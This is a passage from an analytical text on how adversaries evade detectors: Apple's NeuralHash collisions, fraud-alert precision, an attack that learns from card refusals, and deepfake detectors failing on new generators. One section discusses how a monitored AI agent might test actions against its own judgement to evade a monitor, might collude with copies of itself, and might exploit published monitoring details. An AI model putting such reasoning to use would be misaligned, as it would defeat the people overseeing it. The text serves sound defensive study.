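Later experiments support Green's expectation about this type of model, though they used the version already on Apple's computers. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) tried to alter 10,000 ordinary images so that each had the same hash as some picture in a stand-in database of dog photographs. They succeeded with about 90%, often with changes that were hard to see. When they tried only to change an image's hash, they succeeded every time. Some common edits also changed hashes, and making them required no access to the model, so NeuralHash had weaknesses that did not depend on the leak.

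Apple's threshold of 30 matches protected well against accidental flags. In Apple's tests, 100 million harmless photos produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. If accidental matches are independent, a library would need more than five million photos before the chance of 30 matches reached that level. But an attacker who can make one colliding image can make 30, so this calculation doesn't apply to deliberate collisions. Apple relied on the second hash and the reviewers to catch those.

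Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes between forging matches and hiding real ones. Forging a match requires the model and at least one hash from the secret database, and Apple had several defences against it. Hiding a real match requires only the model, and the main defence the post suggests is keeping the model secret, which would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could check the code. The post also points out that anyone could avoid the scan by turning off iCloud photo storage, so Apple could not have designed the system to catch people who tried hard to evade it. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) criticises Apple for focusing on the cryptography and neglecting how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

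Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after protests that included a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, to which the digital rights group EFF had contributed, and abandoned it in December 2022. The company's director of user privacy later said that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to "bulk surveillance", according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). The dispute over what Apple should detect continued. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse material on iCloud and left the problem to lawmakers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

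### What each kind of leak is worth

An attacker can sometimes copy a detector using only its verdicts if attempts are free, but verdicts help little when each attempt is expensive or slow. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Kaspersky copied their own malware detector this way. They submitted harmless and malicious files, recorded the verdicts, trained a substitute model and used it to find malicious files that the real detector let through.

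Eykholt and colleagues also compared attacks that used the full model with attacks that used only its scores. They attacked an image classifier 100 times with each kind of access, and every attack succeeded. The attacks needed about 7 queries on average with the full model and about 63 with scores. After the researchers trained the classifier to resist such attacks, the averages rose to 21 and 72. Even 72 queries are few for a computer. The greater advantage of a full copy is that an attacker can test images on a laptop without sending suspicious queries that the detector's owner could notice.

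Knowing the rules means knowing what the detector covers, what evidence it uses and what happens after a flag. This doesn't help anyone adjust an item to get past the detector, but it may make adjustment unnecessary. A person who knew that Apple would scan only iCloud uploads could avoid NeuralHash without understanding it. Such knowledge also lasts, because retraining a detector makes an old copy less accurate but doesn't change what the detector covers.

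Real attackers often don't use these sophisticated methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a deployed phishing detector in which the few evasive web pages relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling. Leaks can also come from carelessness. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, left source code and credentials on a misconfigured server.

### Limiting what an adversary can learn

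The most direct defence against a search is to limit queries or look for signs that a search is under way. Successive attempts tend to be similar, since the attacker changes only a little each time. Eykholt and colleagues added a tool that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. Against the hardened classifier, it stopped 87 of 100 attacks that used scores. But attackers who mixed in enough harmless queries to push their earlier attempts out of the tool's memory succeeded almost every time. They could also spread their attempts over many accounts, which forces the defender to compare queries across all users. Even then, the attacker has to send more queries and guess how long the memory is, since guessing too low raises the alarm and guessing too high wastes queries.

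Delaying feedback works best against searches where each query depends on the previous answer. If finding a weight takes 20 answers in sequence and each verdict arrives a day late, the search takes 20 days, during which the owner may retrain the detector. Delay does much less against someone collecting scores, because they can send all the messages at once. A detector that blocks messages can't delay feedback, because blocking reveals the verdict immediately.

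A second, secret detector can either catch more bad items or reduce false alarms, depending on its place in the system. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of bad items and their errors are independent. If either one can raise an alarm, only 1% of bad items escape. If the second checks only what the first has flagged, as in Apple's design, the pair misses 19% but raises far fewer false alarms. Apple's second hash could reject forged matches but could not catch an image that the first hash had missed.

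The calculation also depends on whether the two detectors make mistakes independently. Educated Guesswork doubted that Apple's two hashes were fully independent, guessing that they had a similar structure and used different features. If two detectors make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, even if it is secret. The second detector also stays secret only while its verdicts have no visible effect, since an adversary whose item passes the first but still gets blocked will suspect another.

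### What a monitored AI model may already know

A deployed AI agent would struggle to run thousands of test queries, especially if it keeps no memory between sessions. But it may start with information that a spammer would have to work to get.

In March 2026, OpenAI's coding monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models, so an agent could be the same model as its monitor or a closely related one. Related models learn from much of the same data and may make the same mistakes, in which case the monitor can overlook a harmful action that the agent also took to be harmless. An agent that did want to evade its monitor could test an action beforehand by considering how it would judge the action itself. This test is imperfect, because the monitor has different instructions and models do not always predict their own judgments well. If the agent does this in its chain of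 thought, a monitor that reads the chain of thought can also see it.

In an online discussion of OpenAI's March 2026 post, one reader worried that a scheming model would not report another copy of itself. The OpenAI employee who wrote the post agreed that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it. The employee still favoured the most powerful models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour seen so far came mainly from models trying too hard to finish the task. OpenAI also checked each record several times with different monitors, including older models. That should reduce shared errors, but models from one company may be less independent than they look. Another reader noted that a small model trained on a larger model's outputs could inherit the larger model's faults.

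A model may also have learned about monitoring from the web text it was trained on, which can include research papers and company posts about what monitors cover, what they read and how quickly humans respond. This knowledge of the rules may still be accurate when the model is deployed many months later. Unlike an email provider, which can't control what spammers read, a developer can remove these descriptions from the model's training data. Removing all of them would be difficult because other websites repeat the information, and an agent with web access could look it up anyway.

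### Publishing details or keeping them secret

Another reader questioned whether OpenAI should have published the exact share of traffic it monitored. The figure could help a future model that knew it was being observed, was good at pursuing long-term goals and wanted to avoid its monitors. The reader added that a model that capable would probably assume everything was monitored and so would learn little from the figure. The employee replied that other AI companies seemed to be doing less monitoring and that making the practice an industry norm was more important.

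Publication also let outsiders find weaknesses in OpenAI's evidence. The post reported that the monitor had caught everything employees had flagged on their own, and more. A reader called this a low bar and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. The employee expected to catch a model planning such an attack, because its reasoning was still easy to monitor, but added that deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor were a high priority.

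The case for secrecy is much stronger for some details than for others. A model gains little from knowing that monitoring is widespread. It would gain more from a list of the setups the monitor doesn't cover, and more still from the monitor's instructions, thresholds and recent misses. The case is weakest for error rates from adaptive tests, which help outsiders judge a monitor without showing how to defeat it.

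Apple similarly planned to publish the match threshold and let researchers inspect the code on the device, but it kept the second hash secret and offered to let auditors check in a secure room how it had built the database. An AI developer could likewise show outside testers a monitor's instructions and records of what it missed without publishing them. It would also have to keep those documents out of its own training data, or the next model could learn them even if they never leaked to the public.

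## Payment-fraud and money-laundering alerts: the cost of false alarms

Nearly all of a bank's payments are honest, so a detector that flags only 1% of honest payments would still produce mostly false alarms. Banks can afford to have people check only a tiny share of payments, so the number of false alarms largely determines how sensitive their detectors can be.

### From error rates to precision

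Precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let b be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. A random payment is both fraudulent and flagged with probability TPR × b, and both honest and flagged with probability FPR × (1 − b). Precision is the fraudulent part of the total:

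precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and its detector catches 80% of the fraud and flags 1% of the honest payments. The detector flags 800 of the 1,000 frauds and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged payments are fraudulent, a precision of about 7%, so the bank gets more than twelve false alarms for every fraud it catches.

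A flag is still strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of fraud by TPR/FPR, which is 80 here. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so they are still only 80 to 999 after a flag. The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents if harmful actions are as rare as fraud.

Catching more fraud would raise precision only slightly, to 9% even if the detector caught every case. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 14%. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could flag no more than 0.08% of honest payments, or one in 1,250.

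### Why false alarms set the limit

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its hypothetical site has a couple of dozen users and produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions are attempted each day, and each affects about ten records, so only about 20 records in a million show an intrusion.

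If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, with the same false alarm rate, that share falls only to 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one record in 1,000, only 2% of its alerts are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. A 70% detection rate can rise only to 100%, whereas competing products' false alarm rates can differ a thousandfold.

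Axelsson also argued that people stop taking alerts seriously when too many are false, a problem now known as alert fatigue. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false, even if they had time to check them all. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites old security advice that a burglar should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

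Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson found had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined site, though a few had rates that were nearly low enough. He assumed the base rate, and he acknowledged that the results depend on what counts as one item. If software combines all of one user's suspicious records into a single case, the reviewer has fewer cases to read and more evidence in each.

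### How rare payment fraud is

Official figures suggest that payment fraud is usually rarer than the 0.1% in the example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank, reports about 111 billion payments in 2024 made with cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU and three neighbouring countries. Of these payments, 17 million were fraudulent. The table applies the example's detector, which catches 80% of fraud, to the report's fraud rates.

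| Type of payment | Share that is fraudulent | Precision if 1% of honest payments are flagged | False positive rate at which half the alerts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, remote (mostly online) | 0.068% | 5.2% | 0.054% |
| Card, all payments | 0.015% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| Card, in person | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Credit transfer | 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

These shares count only fraud that succeeded, so they understate how often criminals try. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade association. If European banks stop a similar share of card fraud, attempts are about three times as common as the table suggests, but most alerts would still be false alarms.

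The rarest fraud can also cause the largest losses. In the EBA figures, the average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155, compared with €76 for a fraudulent card payment. Credit transfer fraud totalled €2.5 billion in 2024, against €1.3 billion for cards. A bank therefore can't ignore transfers just because their alerts would be less precise.

Criminals also get around checks on who is making a payment by persuading the account holder to make it. In Britain, losses from this kind of fraud, called authorised push payment fraud, rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Cases of unauthorised fraud fell by 17% in the same period. In the EBA figures, manipulation of the payer accounted for 71% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 55% in 2023. Better bank security may have pushed criminals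 towards this method, but they also have more ways to reach victims. Two thirds of authorised push payment fraud in Britain begins online, according to UK Finance, which wants technology companies to bear more of the cost.

### What becomes of the alerts

Banks dismiss most alerts themselves. In a survey by the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America, the average member bank considered 8.9% of its alerts worth investigating and found 2.8% still suspicious after investigation, according to an American Banker opinion piece that argues against relying too heavily on such monitoring. At that rate, staff go through about 36 alerts to find one that stays suspicious, which is close to the level at which Axelsson expected everyone to stop caring. Banks keep reviewing alerts partly because the law requires them to look for financial crime, but a reviewer who has dismissed the last 35 may not read the next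 one closely.

Banks that suspect money laundering (disguising the origin of criminal money) report it to a national financial intelligence unit. The Dutch unit received more than 3 million reports of unusual transactions in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, or about 3%, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026).

That low percentage partly reflects the reporting rules. Companies made 60% of the reports because a transaction had crossed a fixed threshold, such as €15,000 for a credit card payment, and 40% because someone suspected a crime. More than 80% of the transactions that the unit declared suspicious came from the reports based on suspicion. That is roughly 7% of the reports based on suspicion and less than 1% of those based on thresholds, although the unit may have received some of the reports behind these transactions in earlier years. About half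 of the suspicious transactions involved people whom the authorities were already investigating. Reports about these people can still reveal unknown accounts or contacts, but they did not uncover a new suspect.

Switzerland's money-laundering reporting office, MROS, received 21,087 reports in 2025, 39% more than the year before, and sent 1,375 cases to prosecutors, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. One case can combine several reports, so the share of reports that proved useful could be well above the 6.5% found by dividing cases by reports. Germany's financial intelligence unit passed 67,024 analyses to other authorities in 2025, about 24% fewer than the year before. According to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, the unit said this was because it was concentrating on riskier cases as the volume of reports grew.

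None of these percentages is a true measure of precision. Investigators may drop a report because they lack staff or evidence, even if the money was criminal, and a transaction that remains suspicious may still be innocent.

### Working within a review budget

Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alert. One person can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so checking the 10,790 alerts from a million payments in one day would take about 225 analysts. A team of ten can check only 480. It has to rank the alerts and check the most suspicious first, so the effective threshold is the score of the last alert it has time to check.

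If half of the top 480 alerts are fraud, the team catches 240 of the 1,000 frauds, or 24%, even though the detector's true positive rate is 80%. The team would gain more from a detector that ranks the worst few hundred payments well than from one with a higher AUROC, which also measures how well the detector sorts payments that nobody will review. If the number of payments doubles and the team stays the same size, the real threshold for review rises without anyone deciding to raise it.

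Ranking by probability alone would also waste analysts' time on small frauds. A €2,155 transfer with a 5% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of €108, more than twice that of a €76 card payment with a 60% chance. A team that wants to prevent the largest losses should check the transfer first.

The bank can set the threshold for automatic refusals in a similar way. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if a fraud goes through and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Refusing the payment saves p × L on average but costs (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when:

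p > C / (L + C)

If refusing an honest customer costs €20 (an invented figure), the bank should refuse a €76 card payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 21%, and a €2,155 transfer when it exceeds 0.9%. The cost of refusing an honest customer is probably higher for the transfer, because someone whose house deposit fails to arrive has a bigger problem than someone who has to try another card.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. In the EBA figures, customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, but 38% of those from card fraud. A bank that counted only its own losses would let too many fraudulent transfers through. British rules now require banks to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules. This gives banks a stronger reason to stop such payments,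 even if that means more false alarms.

Services can reasonably differ on whether to accept more misses or more false alarms. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, Bursztein (2018) explains that Gmail accepted a miss rate of 0.1% to keep its false positive rate at 0.05%. For recovery of locked accounts, he recommends accepting more false alarms to reduce misses, since letting in a hacker is worse than turning away the owner. He also suggests human review for uncertain cases with high stakes, and a way to appeal.

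Refusing every flagged payment would harm many honest customers. At the average amounts in the EBA figures, the detector in the example would stop 800 frauds worth about €61,000 and 9,990 honest card payments worth about €360,000. Most of that €360,000 wouldn't be lost, because many customers would pay another way, and a shop loses only its profit on a sale that falls through. But some customers would stop using the card, and a few would be stranded without money.

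An extra identity check inconveniences an honest customer much less than a refusal does. The bank can let low-scoring payments through, ask for more proof in the middle range and refuse only the highest scores. For many electronic payments, European rules require strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. In the EBA figures, the card fraud rate when the other party was outside the EEA, where the check may not be compulsory, was about 17 times the domestic rate. The check does not account for all of that difference, since foreign and domestic payments differ in other ways. Among credit transfers, payments with the check had more fraud, probably because banks apply it to riskier ones.

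The EBA suggests that criminals favour small card payments partly because these may be exempt from the extra identity check. Identity checks also do little against authorised push payment fraud, because the real customer passes them, so someone has to question the purpose of the payment. British bank branches train staff to recognise customers who may be under a criminal's influence and to call the police. In 2025 this led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented losses of £58.8 million, an average of nearly £5,000 per call. With that average, a long conversation with a customer is worthwhile even if many of the calls are false alarms.

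### Fraud that stays out of the statistics

A bank needs to know which past payments were fraudulent, both to measure its detector and to train the next one, but it often finds out late. A cardholder may not notice a strange payment until the monthly statement arrives, and the bank then has to investigate the complaint. In the meantime, the bank's data counts the payment as legitimate. The data therefore understates fraud in the most recent weeks, and a detector trained on those weeks learns to treat the newest kinds of fraud as legitimate. If the bank waits for the complaints to come in, its training data is out of date, which is a serious drawback when criminals change their methods quickly.

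The bank also learns most about the payments it flagged, because those are the ones its analysts check. Suppose the detector catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and customers report 150 of the 200 it missed. The bank knows of 950 frauds and calculates a true positive rate of 84%, close to the actual 80%. Nobody reports missed money laundering, because the people involved wanted the payment to go through. If the bank learned about laundering only from its own alerts, it would calculate a true positive rate of 100%, however much it missed.

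Retraining can make this worse. If the bank treats every unflagged payment as honest, payments that use a new laundering method and escape detection enter the training data as examples of normal behaviour. The next detector becomes better at finding the old methods but more likely to classify the new one as harmless. The bank may also never find out whether a payment it refused was honest.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Dutch credit card companies filed 10,771 reports of unusual transactions in 2023, more than 420,000 in 2024 and about 191,000 in 2025. The number jumped mainly because the Dutch central bank had told the companies to report all forms of fraud, including older cases. A detector's owner who used such reports as labels would wrongly infer a large rise in crime.

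### Random checks of unflagged payments

The remedy is to check some unflagged payments at random. Because the detector's score doesn't affect which payments are chosen, the checks can reveal kinds of fraud that the detector doesn't recognise, and a criminal can't avoid being checked by changing the payment. If analysts check 1% of unflagged payments and find two frauds, the best estimate is that the detector missed about 200.

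Missed fraud is hard to measure with random checks because it is very rare. In the example, 200 frauds remain among 989,210 unflagged payments, or about one in 5,000. A random check of 1,000 of these payments would probably find none. The bank could then be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 0.3%, which would allow for nearly 3,000 missed frauds. To find ten frauds, analysts would have to check about 50,000 payments.

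Checking more of the payments that scored just below the threshold makes better use of the analysts' time. Suppose 120 of the 200 missed frauds are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments. A random check of 1,000 of these would find about six, and because the analysts checked one in 20, they would multiply by 20 to estimate the total at 120. They still need to sample the other 969,210 payments, at a lower rate and with a larger multiplier. Otherwise they would miss frauds with very low scores, such as those by criminals who have learned to evade the detector.

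To learn about its false alarms, the bank can let a small random share of flagged payments through and see whether anyone complains. Releasing 1% of the alerts in the example would let through about 108 payments. Eight of them would be fraudulent, costing roughly €600 in total at the average value of card fraud. The same experiment with credit transfers would cost about €17,000.

Random checks only work if the person checking can find out whether a transaction was legitimate. For a card payment, an analyst can ask the cardholder. A money-laundering analyst may look at a carefully disguised transfer and still see nothing wrong, in which case the check misses the same transfer the detector missed.

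### An attack that learns from refusals

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) argues that much research on fooling detectors uses images, and that its methods fit card fraud poorly. An attacker can usually test many altered images before using one, but every attempt at card fraud is a real payment, and a refusal may get the card blocked. However, the fraud doesn't have to look innocent to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the detector ranks as most suspicious.

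Fraudsters can choose the amount and some other details of a payment, but they can't change fixed features of the card. They also usually can't see the past transactions of the card or the payment terminal, both of which detectors use. Earlier attacks required the criminal to put malware on the victim's device to read the card's history, which is much harder than stealing or copying a card. Fraudsters also don't know the detector's exact settings, which change over time.

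Lunghi and colleagues built an attack that works within these limits. In each round, their program received whatever card details a fraudster would know, chose the features under its control and submitted the payment. It earned a reward of 1 if the detector accepted the payment and 0 if not, and used that reward to adjust its choices. The detector was either a random forest, which combines many decision trees, or a small neural network. Each worked alongside a rule that refused payments with extreme values. For comparison, the researchers ran a mimicry attack that copied the statistical pattern of honest payments. Unlike the learning attack, it needed a sample of those payments to begin.

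The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that got through. The real payments were anonymised European card transactions from 2013. For these, the researchers chose at random which features the attacker controlled.

| Payments and detector | Features the attacker controls | Learning attack, first 300 attempts | Learning attack, first 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
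| Simulated, random forest | All | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, random forest | All except card and terminal history | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | All | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | All except card and terminal history | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | A quarter | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | A quarter | 88% | 96% | 26% |

Before the attack, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary fraud in the simulated payments and the neural network caught 81%, so a standard test would not have shown that one was much easier to evade. Putting the card and terminal history beyond the attacker's control protected the random forest well but did nothing for the neural network, probably because the right choice of amount and other details could outweigh the history in the network's decision. Evidence that a fraudster can't change is useful only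 if the detector gives it enough weight.

Real fraudsters would find some of this harder. The detectors in the experiment did not change, whereas a bank would retrain its own. In the test on real payments, the random forest refused about 160 of the program's first 300 attempts, and a real criminal could have lost a card with each refusal. The neural network refused only about 36, so the same attack would have put far fewer cards at risk.

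In another respect, the experiment probably made evasion too hard. Half the payments in its data were fraudulent. The reported precision implies that the detectors for simulated payments wrongly flagged about 4% of honest ones. If only 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, about 2% of these detectors' alerts would be correct. A bank would have to raise the threshold for flagging a payment to remove most of the false alarms, and more of the attacker's payments would then get through.

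## Deepfake detectors in the laboratory and in the field

Cardholders usually report payments they didn't make, so a bank learns about much of the fraud it missed. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that someone has created or altered with AI, and people who believe one have no reason to report it. Developers of deepfake detectors therefore rely on collections of known fakes, and the detectors' results depend heavily on where those fakes came from. Detectors with nearly perfect scores on old collections often do little better than guessing on new ones.

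### What the detectors look for

Some detectors look for mistakes in the content, such as odd blinking, an unnatural head position or mannerisms that the real person doesn't have. In videos with sound, they can also check whether the lips match the words. Other detectors look for traces that the generating software leaves in the pixels. Many image generators, for example, enlarge a small picture in steps, which leaves a faint regular pattern. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) point out that pixel traces can expose a fake that looks flawless, but that detectors relying on them tend to perform poorly on unfamiliar material and resized images.

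Voice detectors often rely on traces of the vocoder, the part of a speech generator that produces the sound wave. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) gives as examples breaks in the wave's phase and distorted formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

Each of these traces is a by-product of a particular way of making a fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that face-swapping programs, the generative adversarial networks of the late 2010s and the diffusion models that have largely replaced them each leave different traces. A detector that has learned one set may not recognise another. Developers of generators also correct visible mistakes because customers want realistic videos, so the evidence can disappear even if nobody is trying to evade a detector.

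Some detectors may never have learned to recognise the traces that image generators leave. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that in GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures, differences in compression and resolution helped distinguish the fakes from the real pictures. A detector could therefore score well on GenImage by recognising types of file.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

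Facebook and several partners ran a public contest for deepfake detectors from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. Entrants trained their detectors on about 119,000 short clips, 100,000 of them fake, and could check their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips. The organisers then ran the entries on 10,000 hidden clips, half of which came from the internet. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models.

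The most accurate model on the public test scored 82.56%. A different model did best on the hidden test, with 65.18%, where guessing would have scored 50%. That model had ranked fourth on the public test, and the runner-up on the hidden test had ranked 37th.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports separate scores for the two halves of the hidden test. The measure is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. A perfect score is zero, and answering "50% likely" for every video gives 0.69. The winning detector scored 0.20 on clips made for the contest, even though they showed people who had not appeared in training, some of them behind new visual effects. On clips from the internet, a new source, it scored 0.66, only slightly better than answering "50% likely" every time.

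The detectors still had some skill on the internet clips, where the best AUROC was 0.734. But when the winning detector's threshold was set low enough to catch 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of its flags were correct. If half of those clips were fake, it was flagging about 77% of the genuine ones. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million ordinary videos might be deepfakes, and at that rate almost every flag would be a false alarm.

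Some of the fall in accuracy may have occurred because entrants could adjust their models until they did well on the public test. A 2026 contest allowed only one submission to its public test and then checked the best entries on a private one. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the rankings hardly changed. Such rules prevent tuning to the test, but they don't make detectors better at spotting unfamiliar fakes.

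### Fakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that journalists, fact-checkers and others found suspicious in 2024 and either sent to the free detection site TrueMedia.org or flagged on X. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, with recordings in 52 languages.

The table gives the range across three freely available detectors for each medium, with the thresholds their developers had chosen.

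| Medium | AUROC on earlier collections | AUROC on the 2024 material | False positive rate on the 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 31–39% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 36–100% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 22–99% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but the fall for video is about 41% when calculated from their published scores for the three video detectors. A 50% fall from a perfect AUROC of 1.0 would leave a detector at 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

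The researchers also tested 22 commercial models from Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop and four other suppliers, but didn't say which results belonged to which company. The best reached 78% accuracy on video and 89% on audio, and none reached 90% in any medium. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

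Chandra and colleagues estimated that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because two analysts disagreed about fewer than one item in ten. But two analysts can agree and both be wrong. The analysts also had more information than the detectors, because they searched for the original footage and read fact-checkers' reports, much as a spam filter uses information about the sender.

The collection may be harder for detectors than ordinary social media posts, since people mostly submit what they can't judge for themselves. But the researchers left out anything they couldn't classify, which may have removed the most convincing fakes.

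Ordinary editing caused many of the errors. Even after the researchers had retrained the audio detectors on part of the collection, background music reduced their accuracy by 18 percentage points and made them miss many more fakes. People who make deepfakes often add music, perhaps without thinking about detectors. Video detectors also performed poorly when only some of the faces were fake or when the fake part wasn't a face.

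### Generators from 2025 and 2026

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent detectors on 2,420 fake clips of a person speaking, made with seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine 1.0. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. They scored between 0.76 and 0.94 AUROC on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips, in which the whole scene was artificial.

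Results also varied greatly between generators. The detector PwTF-DVD scored 0.93 on clips that Wan 2.2 had made from text but 0.27 on clips from Veo 3.1. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

Better-looking fakes are not always harder to detect. Volunteers recognised only 25% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 made from a real opening frame, and they called real videos fake about as often. Three of the detectors scored about 0.8 on the same clips, so they must have used traces that people can't see. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a generator's quality and how hard its videos are to detect.

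*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on fake continuations of real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine generators, including Kling, Runway and Seedance 2.0, produced the fakes from the first frames of 1,830 clips, though some of the companies' filters blocked part of the requests. At a 5% false positive rate, seven detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging videos at random at that rate would catch 5%. The detector ForgeLens caught 25% of the clips from one version of Wan 2.2 but only 3% of those from Seedance 2.0.

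Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a video as people share it on social media. Under these conditions, language models that can process video and were trained specifically to spot fakes caught 1.4% of fakes on average, down from 46%.

Commercial image detectors do better, but they differ widely. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on 79 fake and 21 real images, which they chose to be difficult. The table shows the five commercial services and two general-purpose AI models, Gemini and Claude.

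| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged, of 21 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 52% | 1 | 0.70 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 | 0.79 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 | 0.70 |

TruthScan and Hive ranked the images well, but their thresholds were too high for this collection, so a customer could catch more fakes by lowering them. The test included only 21 real images, too few to show how many more false alarms lower thresholds would cause. Even zero false alarms on 21 images would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 13%.

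Lin, Lin and colleagues found in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) that paid tools also did better than free ones on political deepfakes shared since 2018, but that all of them had trouble with real cases. General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. When the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026).

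Voice detectors have the same problem. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems* found that performance fell sharply on speech from eight newer generators, though it tested only 326 recordings. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found that different detector designs struggled with different types of speech generator. It also reports near-perfect results for UncovAI's commercial detector, but on only three generators.

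### Changes made to fool a detector

In the tests on videos from 2025 and 2026, the researchers used the generators' output without altering it to fool the detectors. The detectors failed because the material was unfamiliar. Deliberate changes cause a separate kind of failure, which can affect even a detector that handles new generators well.

Carlini and Farid studied such a detector in 2020. Its developers had trained it on images from a single generator, yet it scored about 0.95 AUROC on images from almost all the other generators tested. Compression and blurring hardly affected it. But an attacker with full access to the detector could reduce its AUROC to 0.0005 by making small changes to the fakes, so it rated nearly every fake as more genuine than the real images. An attacker with no access still reduced its AUROC to 0.22.

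A detector's resistance to compression is poor evidence of its resistance to attack, and vice versa, because an attacker chooses changes to the image that exploit the detector's weaknesses, while compression changes the image regardless of them.

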